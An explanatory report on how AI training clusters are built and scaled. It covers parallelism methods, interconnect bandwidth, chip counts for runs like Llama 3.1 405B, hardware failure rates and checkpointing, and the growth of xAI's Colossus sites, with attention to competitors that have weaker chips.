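# System-level scaling of AI training clusters and what it demands of competitors

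## What a training cluster consists of

A training cluster is a set of AI chips linked so that they can train one model together. The chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. The largest projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At that size, the cluster's speed also depends on memory, cables, switches, power, cooling, and the software that divides up the work.

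Governments take an interest in training clusters because they treat the chips as strategic goods. The United States has broadly restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Huawei now makes its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. How much such a restriction hurts depends partly on whether the rest of a cluster can make up for weak chips.

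### One training step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text well, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, divide a training step into four phases:

1. In the forward pass, text goes through the layers in order and the model produces a prediction at each position. The intermediate results that flow from layer to layer are its activations.
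2. In the backward pass, the chips work back from the last layer to the first and calculate a gradient for every parameter: how much the error would change if that parameter changed.
3. A full batch runs to roughly one to ten million tokens, usually too many to process at once. So the chips repeat both passes on smaller portions and add up the gradients.
4. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, updates every parameter.

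Each chip in a cluster processes only part of the text or holds only part of the model. The chips therefore have to exchange results, some during the forward and backward passes and some just before the weight update.

Training a large model on one chip would take too long and need more memory than the chip has. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that a single GPU would need more than three years to train a model of 1.3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on a trillion tokens. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) counts 16 bytes of memory per parameter for a common training set-up. That covers the weights, the gradients, a more precise master copy of the weights, and the optimiser's state, which consists of running averages for each parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.6 terabytes before storing any activations. That would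 fill twenty Nvidia H100s, the standard chip of 2023, which hold 80 gigabytes each. On the same count, Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 45 terabytes.

(For the largest runs time is much the tighter limit. About a hundred H100s could hold the training state of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta used more than 16,000.)

### Four ways of dividing the work

**Data parallelism** gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and different text to work on. Before each update, the copies combine their gradients with an all-reduce, which sums a block of data across a group of chips and gives every chip the total. The block is as big as the model, but the exchange happens only once per update. Chips can send the gradients of the later layers while still computing the earlier ones, so they wait only for whatever is left to send at the end. Plain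 data parallelism saves no memory because every copy is complete. A variant called ZeRO-3 spreads the stored state over the copies and fetches pieces when a chip needs them, which raises traffic to about 1.5 times that of the plain version.

**Pipeline parallelism** puts consecutive groups of layers on different chips. Each chip sends activations to the next one and, on the backward pass, gradients to the previous one, so only neighbours exchange data. A chip can't start until its input arrives, which leaves chips at the far end of the pipeline idle at the start of each batch. Engineers call these gaps bubbles. Splitting each batch into smaller portions shrinks the bubbles without changing the total amount of data sent.

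**Tensor parallelism** splits individual layers across chips. Each chip does part of every large matrix multiplication, and the chips must combine their partial results before the next operation can start. In the basic scheme, this takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. The chips generally have no other work during these all-reduces, so they wait.

**Expert parallelism** places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. The experts are many sub-networks that replace part of a layer, and the model sends each token to only a few of them; DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, uses eight of 256. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, those that a token actually uses, but memory depends on the total because the cluster must store every expert. In each layer with experts, a token's data travels to the chips that hold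 its experts and back, and the chips wait for both transfers. Traffic is also uneven because some experts attract more tokens than others.

The table shows example sizes. Avesani and colleagues calculated the first three rows for a model like GPT-2, with about 128 million parameters, on eight GPUs. Xu and colleagues estimated the last row for DeepSeek-V3, assuming 512 tokens on each chip and all the chosen experts elsewhere.

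| Method | What moves | How often | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients | Once per update | 256 MB |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients | Once each way per portion of text, between neighbours | 50 MB each way |
| Tensor | Partial results | Four times per layer | 50 MB, every 1.5 ms in the forward pass |
| Expert | Token data | Out and back in each mixture-of-experts layer | 59 MB out, about the same back |

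Tensor parallelism requires more communication than the last column suggests. The small model has 12 layers, so one portion of text requires 48 all-reduces on a total of 2.4 GB of data, compared with 256 MB for a whole update's gradients. Engineers therefore try to keep tensor groups, and expert groups where possible, on the fastest links in the building. Pipeline and data parallelism can better tolerate slower links.

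### From the die to the network

The smallest unit is the die, the piece of silicon that carries the processor's circuits. Manufacturers join one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single package, and "chip" here means that whole package. HBM holds the chip's share of the parameters, gradients and activations and delivers them to the arithmetic units. If the memory is too slow, even a fast processor sits idle much of the time. A chip with more memory can hold a larger share of the model, so the model needs to be split into fewer pieces. Xu and colleagues list 80 GB for the H100, 128 GB for Huawei's Ascend 910C and 288 GB for AMD's MI355X. Epoch AI reports that HBM is also the most expensive component of an AI chip. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it.

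A server typically holds eight chips, along with ordinary processors and network cards. Servers are mounted in racks. In newer designs such as Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 GPUs, the whole rack is a single computer. Epoch AI estimates that the parts of the accelerators from four designers cost about $53 billion in 2025. That excludes the further cost of switches, network cards, host processors, cooling, power delivery and buildings.

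For training, the most important boundary in a cluster is the edge of the scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by the fastest links. Inside it, bandwidth is high and delays are short and predictable. Nvidia's domains are also non-blocking, meaning that every chip can send to any other at full speed at the same time. A domain may be a server, a rack or many racks, because Xu and colleagues define it by performance rather than by a fixed number of chips. Nvidia's domains have grown from 8 GPUs to 72, with 1,152 planned (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026, *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*). Other vendors' domains have also grown, and *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), a study of training software for rack-scale domains, puts the current range at tens to thousands of accelerators per domain.

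The scale-out network joins the domains into a cluster, usually over InfiniBand or a form of Ethernet. Data passes through several switches and competes with other traffic, so it arrives more slowly and less predictably than it does within a domain.

Links inside a server are much faster than the network between servers. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs in each server. Each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second over the links inside its server, but only 100 gigabytes per second to other servers, through a single 800-gigabit network port. Any group of more than eight GPUs that work closely together therefore has to send some of its data over a connection that is nine times slower.

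Bandwidth figures given here are one-way, meaning they count only what a chip can send per second. Vendors often add both directions together, and some papers repeat the doubled numbers. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) lists 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU in an Nvidia GB300 rack, which is 900 gigabytes each way. A table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists 600, 900 and 1,800 gigabytes per second for three generations of Nvidia's links, without marking them as two-way totals. A reader who mixes the two conventions could take the H100's 900 (two-way) as equal to the B200's 900 (one-way), when the B200 has twice the bandwidth.

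### How long an exchange takes

Engineers estimate the time for an exchange with a simple formula:

time ≈ rounds × delay + data ÷ bandwidth

The rounds are the steps that must happen one after another, and the delay is the fixed time each round takes, however little data it carries. For example, eight chips might perform an all-reduce on a 268 MB block, the size Xu and colleagues calculate for Llama 3.1 405B when it processes 8,192 tokens. A common method arranges the chips in a ring and passes pieces of the block around it. With n chips, this takes 2(n − 1) rounds, and each chip sends 2(n − 1)/n times the block. For eight chips, that is 14 rounds and about 470 MB sent per chip. Suppose the delay is 5 microseconds per round.

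- Over links of 900 GB/s, the exchange takes 0.07 ms of delay plus 0.52 ms of sending, or about 0.6 ms.
- Over a port of 100 GB/s, it takes 0.07 ms plus 4.7 ms, or about 4.8 ms.

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. At four all-reduces per layer, the exchanges in one forward and backward pass would take about 0.3 seconds in the first case and 2.4 seconds in the second. For very small messages, by contrast, the 14 delays make up nearly all of the time, so faster links hardly help.

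The formula omits the time chips spend waiting for each other, because it assumes they all reach the exchange together. Devraj and colleagues recorded about 300,000 exchanges while fine-tuning four language models on groups of four or eight GPUs. Identical chips with equal work reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart, so the wait can last as long as the 0.6 ms exchange above. In an eight-GPU domain, waiting for the slowest chip took up nearly 40% of tensor parallelism's communication time. Most of that waiting came from small differences in how long the same matrix multiplication took on different chips, which more bandwidth would not reduce.

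The wait should also grow with domain size, since the slowest of 72 chips is on average slower than the slowest of eight. Devraj and colleagues calculate that a 72-GPU domain needs 3.3 times the bandwidth that standard simulators predict to keep communication below 12% of each step. They extrapolated this from much smaller groups, although their model did match the variation in computing times they measured in a 128-GPU job. If the result holds, larger domains still help, but by less than one would expect from their bandwidth.

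### Counting computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Researchers measure training runs in total FLOP and chips in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip's data sheet gives its peak FLOP/s, but Epoch AI notes that real training runs fall well short of it. Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into the model's own calculations. Bubbles, slow memory and waiting reduce it. Xu and colleagues assume 40% utilisation in their estimates for Llama.

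A cluster's output depends as much on utilisation as on the number of chips, so 8,000 chips at 50% utilisation do the same work as 10,000 at 40%. Software can change utilisation considerably. *Mixture-of-Kittens* reports that a new method for the exchanges between experts raised training throughput by 41% without any change of hardware. This result came from 512 GPUs at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools.

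Analysts compare fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. If a chip cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, it uses the chip's 16-bit rate. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

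The unit is convenient but crude. It leaves out memory, links and utilisation, so two fleets with equal totals may train a model at very different speeds. Epoch AI has itself looked for a better measure for inference, the running of finished models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by the new index, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures can't be used to correct the unit for training, which loads the hardware differently.

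Some people think the growth of these systems magnifies the disadvantage of having weaker chips. A competitor with weaker chips needs more of them for the same run, and therefore more links, switches and electricity. Each added chip can also fail or keep the others waiting. Others think larger systems offer a way around the disadvantage. A competitor can join more chips in a wider domain, train mixture-of-experts models that need less arithmetic per token, write software that exchanges data between chips while they compute, and use more power and money to make up for what its chips lack. Which view fits better depends on how fast the overheads grow as a competitor adds chips, and on whether it can get enough of them.

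## Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs: how many chips a run needs and how often they fail

In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. By late 2026 that is a mid-sized run, and several companies have clusters of more than 100,000 chips. The run is still a good example of how big a cluster has to be and what goes wrong inside one, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it in unusual detail, including a count of every interruption over 54 days.

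### From a deadline to a chip count

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because the chips calculate gradients for the activations as well as for the parameters. Llama 3.1 is a dense model, meaning that every token uses every parameter, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

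6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The number of chips then depends on how soon the run has to finish:

chips for computing = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds available)

An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. With 40% utilisation and 60 days, Xu and colleagues get 18,478 H100s, reasonably close to what Meta used. A similar division gives the minimum for memory:

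chips for memory = bytes of training state ÷ usable memory per chip

At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state is about 6.5 terabytes. Xu and colleagues assume that a job can use 80% of a chip's memory, or 64 GB on an H100, so holding the training state takes 102 chips. A cluster of that size would need about 30 years to train the model, so the deadline determines how many chips the run needs. Halving the deadline doubles the number of chips needed for computing but doesn't change the number needed for memory.

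(Meta's 54 days of failure records cover only part of the run. To finish in 54 days, 16,384 GPUs would each have had to sustain almost 500 trillion FLOP/s, and the best rate Meta reported was 430.)

Xu and colleagues repeat the calculation for other chips, keeping the 60 days and the 40%:

| Chip | Memory | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Chips for memory | Chips for a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
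| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 989 | 102 | 18,478 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 2,250 | 45 | 8,125 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2,517 | 29 | 7,265 |
| Google TPU7x | 206 GB | 2,307 | 40 | 7,925 |
| Google TPU v5p | 102 GB | 459 | 80 | 39,829 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | about 780 | 64 | 23,438 |

The run needs 27% more chips on Huawei's 910C than on the H100, or the same number of chips and 16 more days, which looks like a manageable handicap. But it needs 2.9 times as many 910Cs as B200s. These counts assume that every chip reaches 40% utilisation, which a buyer of less familiar hardware can't take for granted. At 30%, the 910C count would rise to about 31,000.

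A competitor can also train a model that needs less computation. Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the US company Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a total of 23.8 trillion training tokens, so the formula yields about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. On Xu and colleagues' assumptions, training would take about 1,600 H100s for 60 days instead of 18,478. The memory minimum, which depends on total parameters, rises slightly to 126 chips. The saving from a sparse design is much larger than the gap between an H100 and a 910C, but a competitor with better chips can use the same design.

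### Fitting the model onto the network

Memory matters more for how many chips share one copy of the model. Meta split each layer across eight GPUs, using tensor parallelism, and divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages. One copy therefore took up 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, somewhat above the memory minimum of 102. On 16,384 GPUs Meta ran 128 copies side by side on different text. (Xu and colleagues' estimate of 18,478 rounds up to 145 copies, or 18,560 GPUs.)

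Each group of eight GPUs sat inside one server, connected by the fastest links. In the earlier all-reduce example, each chip sends about 470 MB. Xu and colleagues allow 1 to 2 milliseconds for this, so each chip needs 235 to 470 GB/s of bandwidth. The time allowance is their assumption, so the range is only a rough guide. An H100 can send 450 GB/s to the other GPUs in its server, but only 50 GB/s over the network in Meta's cluster.

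At those speeds, the 504 exchanges in one forward and backward pass take about half a second inside the server and nearly five seconds over the network. Eight H100s running at their peak rate would need about 2.5 seconds to do the arithmetic for the example's 8,192 tokens. So if Meta had spread its tensor groups over several servers, the GPUs could have spent more time exchanging partial results than computing them.

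The rest of the traffic could use much slower connections. Meta's network linked 3,072 GPUs into a pod at full speed, but between pods it had a seventh of the capacity needed for every GPU to send at once. Meta arranged the job to keep traffic between pods low, with data parallelism at the outermost level.

Adding chips still reduced efficiency. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs, it kept the batch at 16 million tokens, so each copy of the model got 16 sequences of text per update instead of 32. Pipeline bubbles therefore took up a larger share of the time, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, a small loss for doubling the cluster. But with the same batch and layout on 131,072 GPUs, each copy would get only two sequences to fill a 16-stage pipeline. To use that many chips well, a developer has to enlarge the batch or divide the model differently.

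### What stopped the run

During the 54 days, the job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or changes to the set-up. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

Meta has since published a similar list for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. It appears in the work of Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The two lists use slightly different categories, but they match well enough to compare:

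| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3.1, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (processor) | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Maintenance of a server | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Devices on a server's internal links | not listed | 122 (18%) |
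| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
| Everything else | 72 (17%) | 188 (28%) |

(Meta's own table prints 30.1% for faulty GPUs in the Llama run. The counts add up to 419, though, and 148 of 419 is 35%. The often-quoted total of 58.7% for all GPU problems inherits the slip; the counts give 64%.)

Processor faults fell from the most common cause of failure to the fourth after Meta fixed particular failure modes and got quicker at removing malfunctioning GPUs. High-bandwidth memory became the main cause. That fits a production study cited in *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting failed jobs. The study found uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often on 96 GB H100s as on older 40 GB A100s. The error rate rose faster than memory capacity, so newer chips won't necessarily be more reliable.

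Silent data corruption is rare but disruptive. A chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and the all-reduce then spreads that number to every copy of the model. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 of their numerical interruptions to seven servers, and some searches took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of how these errors affect training.

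Some faulty parts slow the job without stopping it, and a single one can hold back thousands of chips. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software, cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. Neither column of the table includes slowdowns, so the counts understate how much faults delay training.

### More chips, less time between failures

Suppose each chip, together with its share of the server and the network, has a small and constant chance *r* of failing per day. If the failures are independent, *N* chips suffer *N* × *r* failures per day between them. In ordinary training one failure stops everything, so the mean time between interruptions is:

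M = 1 ÷ (N × r)

Llama 3.1's training run had 419 interruptions in about 885,000 GPU-days, or one per GPU every 5.8 years. That would be a good record for a single machine, but across 16,384 GPUs it means an interruption every 3.1 hours. The time between interruptions shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, so at the same rate a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 30 minutes.

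Meta's engineers tested the rule on two research clusters of A100s, RSC-1 and RSC-2, in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). For jobs on more than 32 GPUs, they found that the time between failures did shrink roughly in proportion to the number of chips. (One figure fits badly: they give 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, where RSC-1's overall failure rate would imply about 29.)

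The rate *r* is much less dependable than the rule. On RSC-1 it ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day within a year, as driver bugs and bad cables came and went. It also differs between clusters. The last column of the table below applies the formula to each reported rate, assuming eight GPUs per Meta server. The Beam figures come from Reflection AI's training records, and the figures for the 504 B200s come from Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a South Korean training cluster.

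| Cluster or run | GPUs | Interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day | Time between interruptions at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 16,384 | 0.47 | 30 minutes |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 0.29 | 50 minutes |
| Meta's RSC-1 | jobs above 128 | 0.81 | 18 minutes |
| Meta's RSC-2 | jobs above 128 | 0.29 | 49 minutes |
| Beam | 6,144 | 0.77 | 19 minutes |
| Lablup's cluster | 504 | 0.61 | 23 minutes |

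The operators don't count the same things (Reflection AI counts recoveries, and Lablup includes some cases of poor performance), so small differences mean little, but all their figures fall between about 18 and 50 minutes. *MCCL* cites an estimate for only the cables between servers and switches. If each cable lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose a cable in less than half an hour.

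Running the cluster well seems to matter as much as the hardware. A few bad servers cause a large share of failures, so failures are not really independent. In Lablup's cluster, operators kept suspect servers out of multi-server jobs, and three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of those exclusions. Meta's two research clusters had 40 "lemon" servers, which kept breaking jobs but passed the usual checks. Removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%.

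Making up for weaker chips by using more of them also means more failures, if each chip is equally reliable. A cluster of 23,438 Ascends would then fail 2.9 times as often as the 8,125 B200s it replaces. That is a real disadvantage, but RSC-1's failure rate was almost three times RSC-2's, even though both clusters had the same owner and the same kind of GPU. All the rates above come from Nvidia hardware. Meituan's run on 50,000 Chinese accelerators tests whether other chips can match them.

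### Saving and restarting

To avoid starting from scratch after a failure, a training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can resume. Frequent saving wastes time on saves, while infrequent saving means repeating more work after each failure. If each save pauses the job for a time *s*, the job saves once every interval *T*, and a restart takes *R*, then:

share of time lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M) + R/M

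The middle term has a 2 in it because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The first two terms are smallest when they are equal, which gives the Daly–Young rule:

T = √(2 × s × M)

With this interval, saving and repeating work together take up a share √(2s/M) of the job's time. At Llama's 3.1 hours between interruptions, if each save pauses the job for five minutes, as Meta's engineers assumed for the research clusters, the best interval is 43 minutes and the job loses about 23% of its time, not counting restarts. If the pause is ten seconds, the best interval is about 8 minutes and the loss is 4%. At 100,000 chips and 30 minutes between interruptions, a ten-second save is needed every 3 minutes and the loss is about 10%. The formula is an approximation that works only while *T* and *R* are much shorter than *M*, so it is least reliable for the largest clusters.

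Fast saving is largely a matter of storage and software. Meta's storage system for Llama could take in 2 terabytes per second, enough to write all 6.5 terabytes of training state in a little over three seconds. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps backup copies on other machines in the cluster, so a job doesn't have to fetch them from remote storage. This lets it save after every training step with less than 0.9% overhead, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). ByteDance also keeps spare machines ready to join the job, and when it can't quickly tell which machine has failed, it replaces the whole group that might contain the fault. With these methods, a job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of three months on productive training.

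Other operators have reached similar figures. Meta reported more than 90% productive time for Llama and 95–97% for the job on about 32,000 GPUs. Reflection AI managed only 77.0% over Beam's 21.9 days of pretraining, but 92.3% after it fixed its early problems. At a scale of 5,000 to 30,000 chips, a competent operator therefore loses roughly 3–10% of its time to failures.

The time lost to restarts is harder to reduce at larger scale. The loss from saving grows with the square root of the chip count, but the loss from restarts, R/M, grows in direct proportion to it, even if a restart always takes the same time. In practice, restarts take longer on bigger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that opening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart took minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for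 a normal step. A restart at 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes. They estimated 18 minutes between failures, so a ten-minute restart would leave eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%.

Their remedy is to stop only part of the cluster. They divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, the other 11 groups keep training. The broken group restarts, copies the current weights from a working group, and contributes a gradient of zero to the update in which it rejoins. In a test on the full cluster, losing and regaining a group stalled the job for about three minutes. They traced about 90 seconds of that to a bug and a power-control feature they have since changed. They calculate that the method would raise productive time from 44% to 80%. To see whether the missing groups harm the model, they trained much smaller models on 256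 GPUs with deliberate failures and found no clear difference by the end of training.

The 44% figure is open to some doubt. Salpekar and colleagues' job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and at that rate a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes. Ordinary ten-minute restarts would then leave 80% of the time for training, and the new method about 93%. A network spread over several buildings may well fail more often than a smaller one, so 18 minutes could be right for that cluster, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs doesn't necessarily lose half its time to failures, even with the older method.

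### Apertus: a public institution tries it

Meta and ByteDance have large teams for this work and clusters built for it. The group that trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, started with neither. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich trained it in 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on Alps, a machine that also runs climate models and other scientific jobs. The main run took about three months and over six million GPU-hours. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what the team had to repair.

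Most of the problems were in software and storage. Other users' jobs slowed the shared file system, so the engineers moved the training data to flash storage. Servers kept crashing because of a Linux kernel bug that was fixed in 2022 but was still present in the newest kernel the centre had approved for Alps. A fault in Nvidia's runtime compiler occasionally crashed small jobs at start-up and made a failed start almost certain at full scale. Control messages got stuck behind ordinary network traffic. The operating system filled GPU memory with cached files.

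After these repairs, the team reached about 80% strong-scaling efficiency on 4,096 GPUs. Strong scaling means giving the same job to more chips, so the 4,096 GPUs did the work of about 3,300 with no scaling losses. Each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second, which is roughly 300 trillion FLOP/s by the six-operations rule, or 31% of an H100's peak. Meta got 41% with four times as many GPUs. At 31%, a buyer needs about a third more chips than at 41% to meet the same deadline, which is more than the difference between the H100 and the Ascend 910C in the table of chip counts.

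Small tests would not have caught many of these problems. Lablup, in South Korea, similarly hit a storage bottleneck at 60 servers that had not appeared in tests on two to four. Engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps, helped the Swiss team work on the faults and co-authored the paper. A developer that obtains restricted chips through intermediaries can't expect that kind of support, and one that buys domestic chips depends on how well their maker can provide it.

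## xAI's Colossus sites: why the largest clusters keep growing

Meta's 16,384 H100s did not stay near the top for long. In September 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started up Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, Tennessee. By November 2026 a second site nearby, Colossus 2, had almost fifteen times the computing capacity of that initial cluster. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026 and now owns both sites.

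### How xAI built them

xAI put Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to build a shell. Musk announced that the job took 122 days from start to finish, as Fortune (2024) reported. Others had told the company to expect 24 months, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory*.

Epoch AI tracks both sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. The table combines Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2* with Epoch AI's total for late November 2026. Capacity, power and cost are running totals for each site. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw, and cooling and other overheads add 20–50%.

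| Date | Site | Chips added | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | 50,000 H100, 50,000 H200 | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 30,000 GB200 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |
| Oct 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
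| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | at least 220,000 GB300 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | not itemised | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | not given |
| Early 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | not itemised | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

(GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia's names for its B200 and B300 GPUs when it sells them together with its own host processors.)

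A cluster can use only as many chips as its building can power and cool. In September 2025 Epoch AI cut its estimate for Colossus 1 from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, apparently because xAI had removed some air chillers before the replacement cooling towers were ready. The estimate recovered in November.

The network at Colossus 1 is large but fairly conventional. Each GPU has its own 400-gigabit network card, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, so it can send 50 GB/s outside its server, the same as in Meta's cluster. xAI arranged the first 100,000 GPUs in almost 200 arrays of 512. The network has three tiers of switches, which use Nvidia's Spectrum-X, a form of Ethernet. Nvidia told Fierce Sensors that the network maintained 95% data throughput, while standard Ethernet would reach 60% at that scale. Nvidia was comparing its own product with the alternatives,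 so the 60% figure deserves some suspicion.

xAI started clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its share sale, gives 91 days for bringing the first cluster online and 64 days for the second, against an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. The 91 days can't cover the whole job, because almost eight months passed between the land clearing and the satellite image in which Epoch AI judged the first cluster complete. Even eight months is far less than the benchmark. The work was also expensive. SpaceX's AI business spent $12.7 billion on capital investment in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

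Much of the speed came from not waiting for the electricity grid. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts on-site generation for Colossus 2 at about 1,300 MW, with grid power only at Colossus 1. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, count 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries already being installed at the site, which would run the computing equipment for a little under five hours. On November 29 Musk announced a grid connection that would add almost a gigawatt. The utility has confirmed neither the amount nor a date, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

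Readers can easily mistake announced plans like that one for installed capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, the two sites had about 1.6 GW installed in late November. SpaceX reported 1.7 GW at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). The difference is well within the estimates' margin of error. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives an 80% chance that a figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

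In September, SpaceX planned to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year, for a total of almost 1.44 million (Morales, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*). Epoch AI's November figures imply about 810,000 GPUs at the two sites, if the newest chips at Colossus 2 resemble the earlier ones. On that estimate, most of the planned addition was still missing with a month left in the year. SpaceX's target for 2027 is about 13 GW across all its sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is possible, and found 3.6 GW under construction.

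### From Summit to Colossus 2

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Its series starts with Summit, a US government machine for scientific research with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. The later rows come from Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites and the directory entries above.

| Date | Largest known site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
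|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2019 | Summit | US Department of Energy | about 1,750 |
| Sept 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| Feb 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 300,000 |
| Oct 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,112,000 |
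| Nov 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,475,000 |

(The figure for Summit follows from its chip count. A footnote by Pilz and colleagues makes the machine ten times faster, which contradicts their own statement that Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit.)

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the ten leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. V100s dominated at first, then A100s, and by mid-2024 H100s made up more than half of the total. In Epoch AI's data, the performance of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Growth clearly hasn't slowed, although the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Pilz and colleagues measure 16-bit arithmetic and include government machines, while Epoch AI follows only the largest site and measures 8-bit arithmetic.

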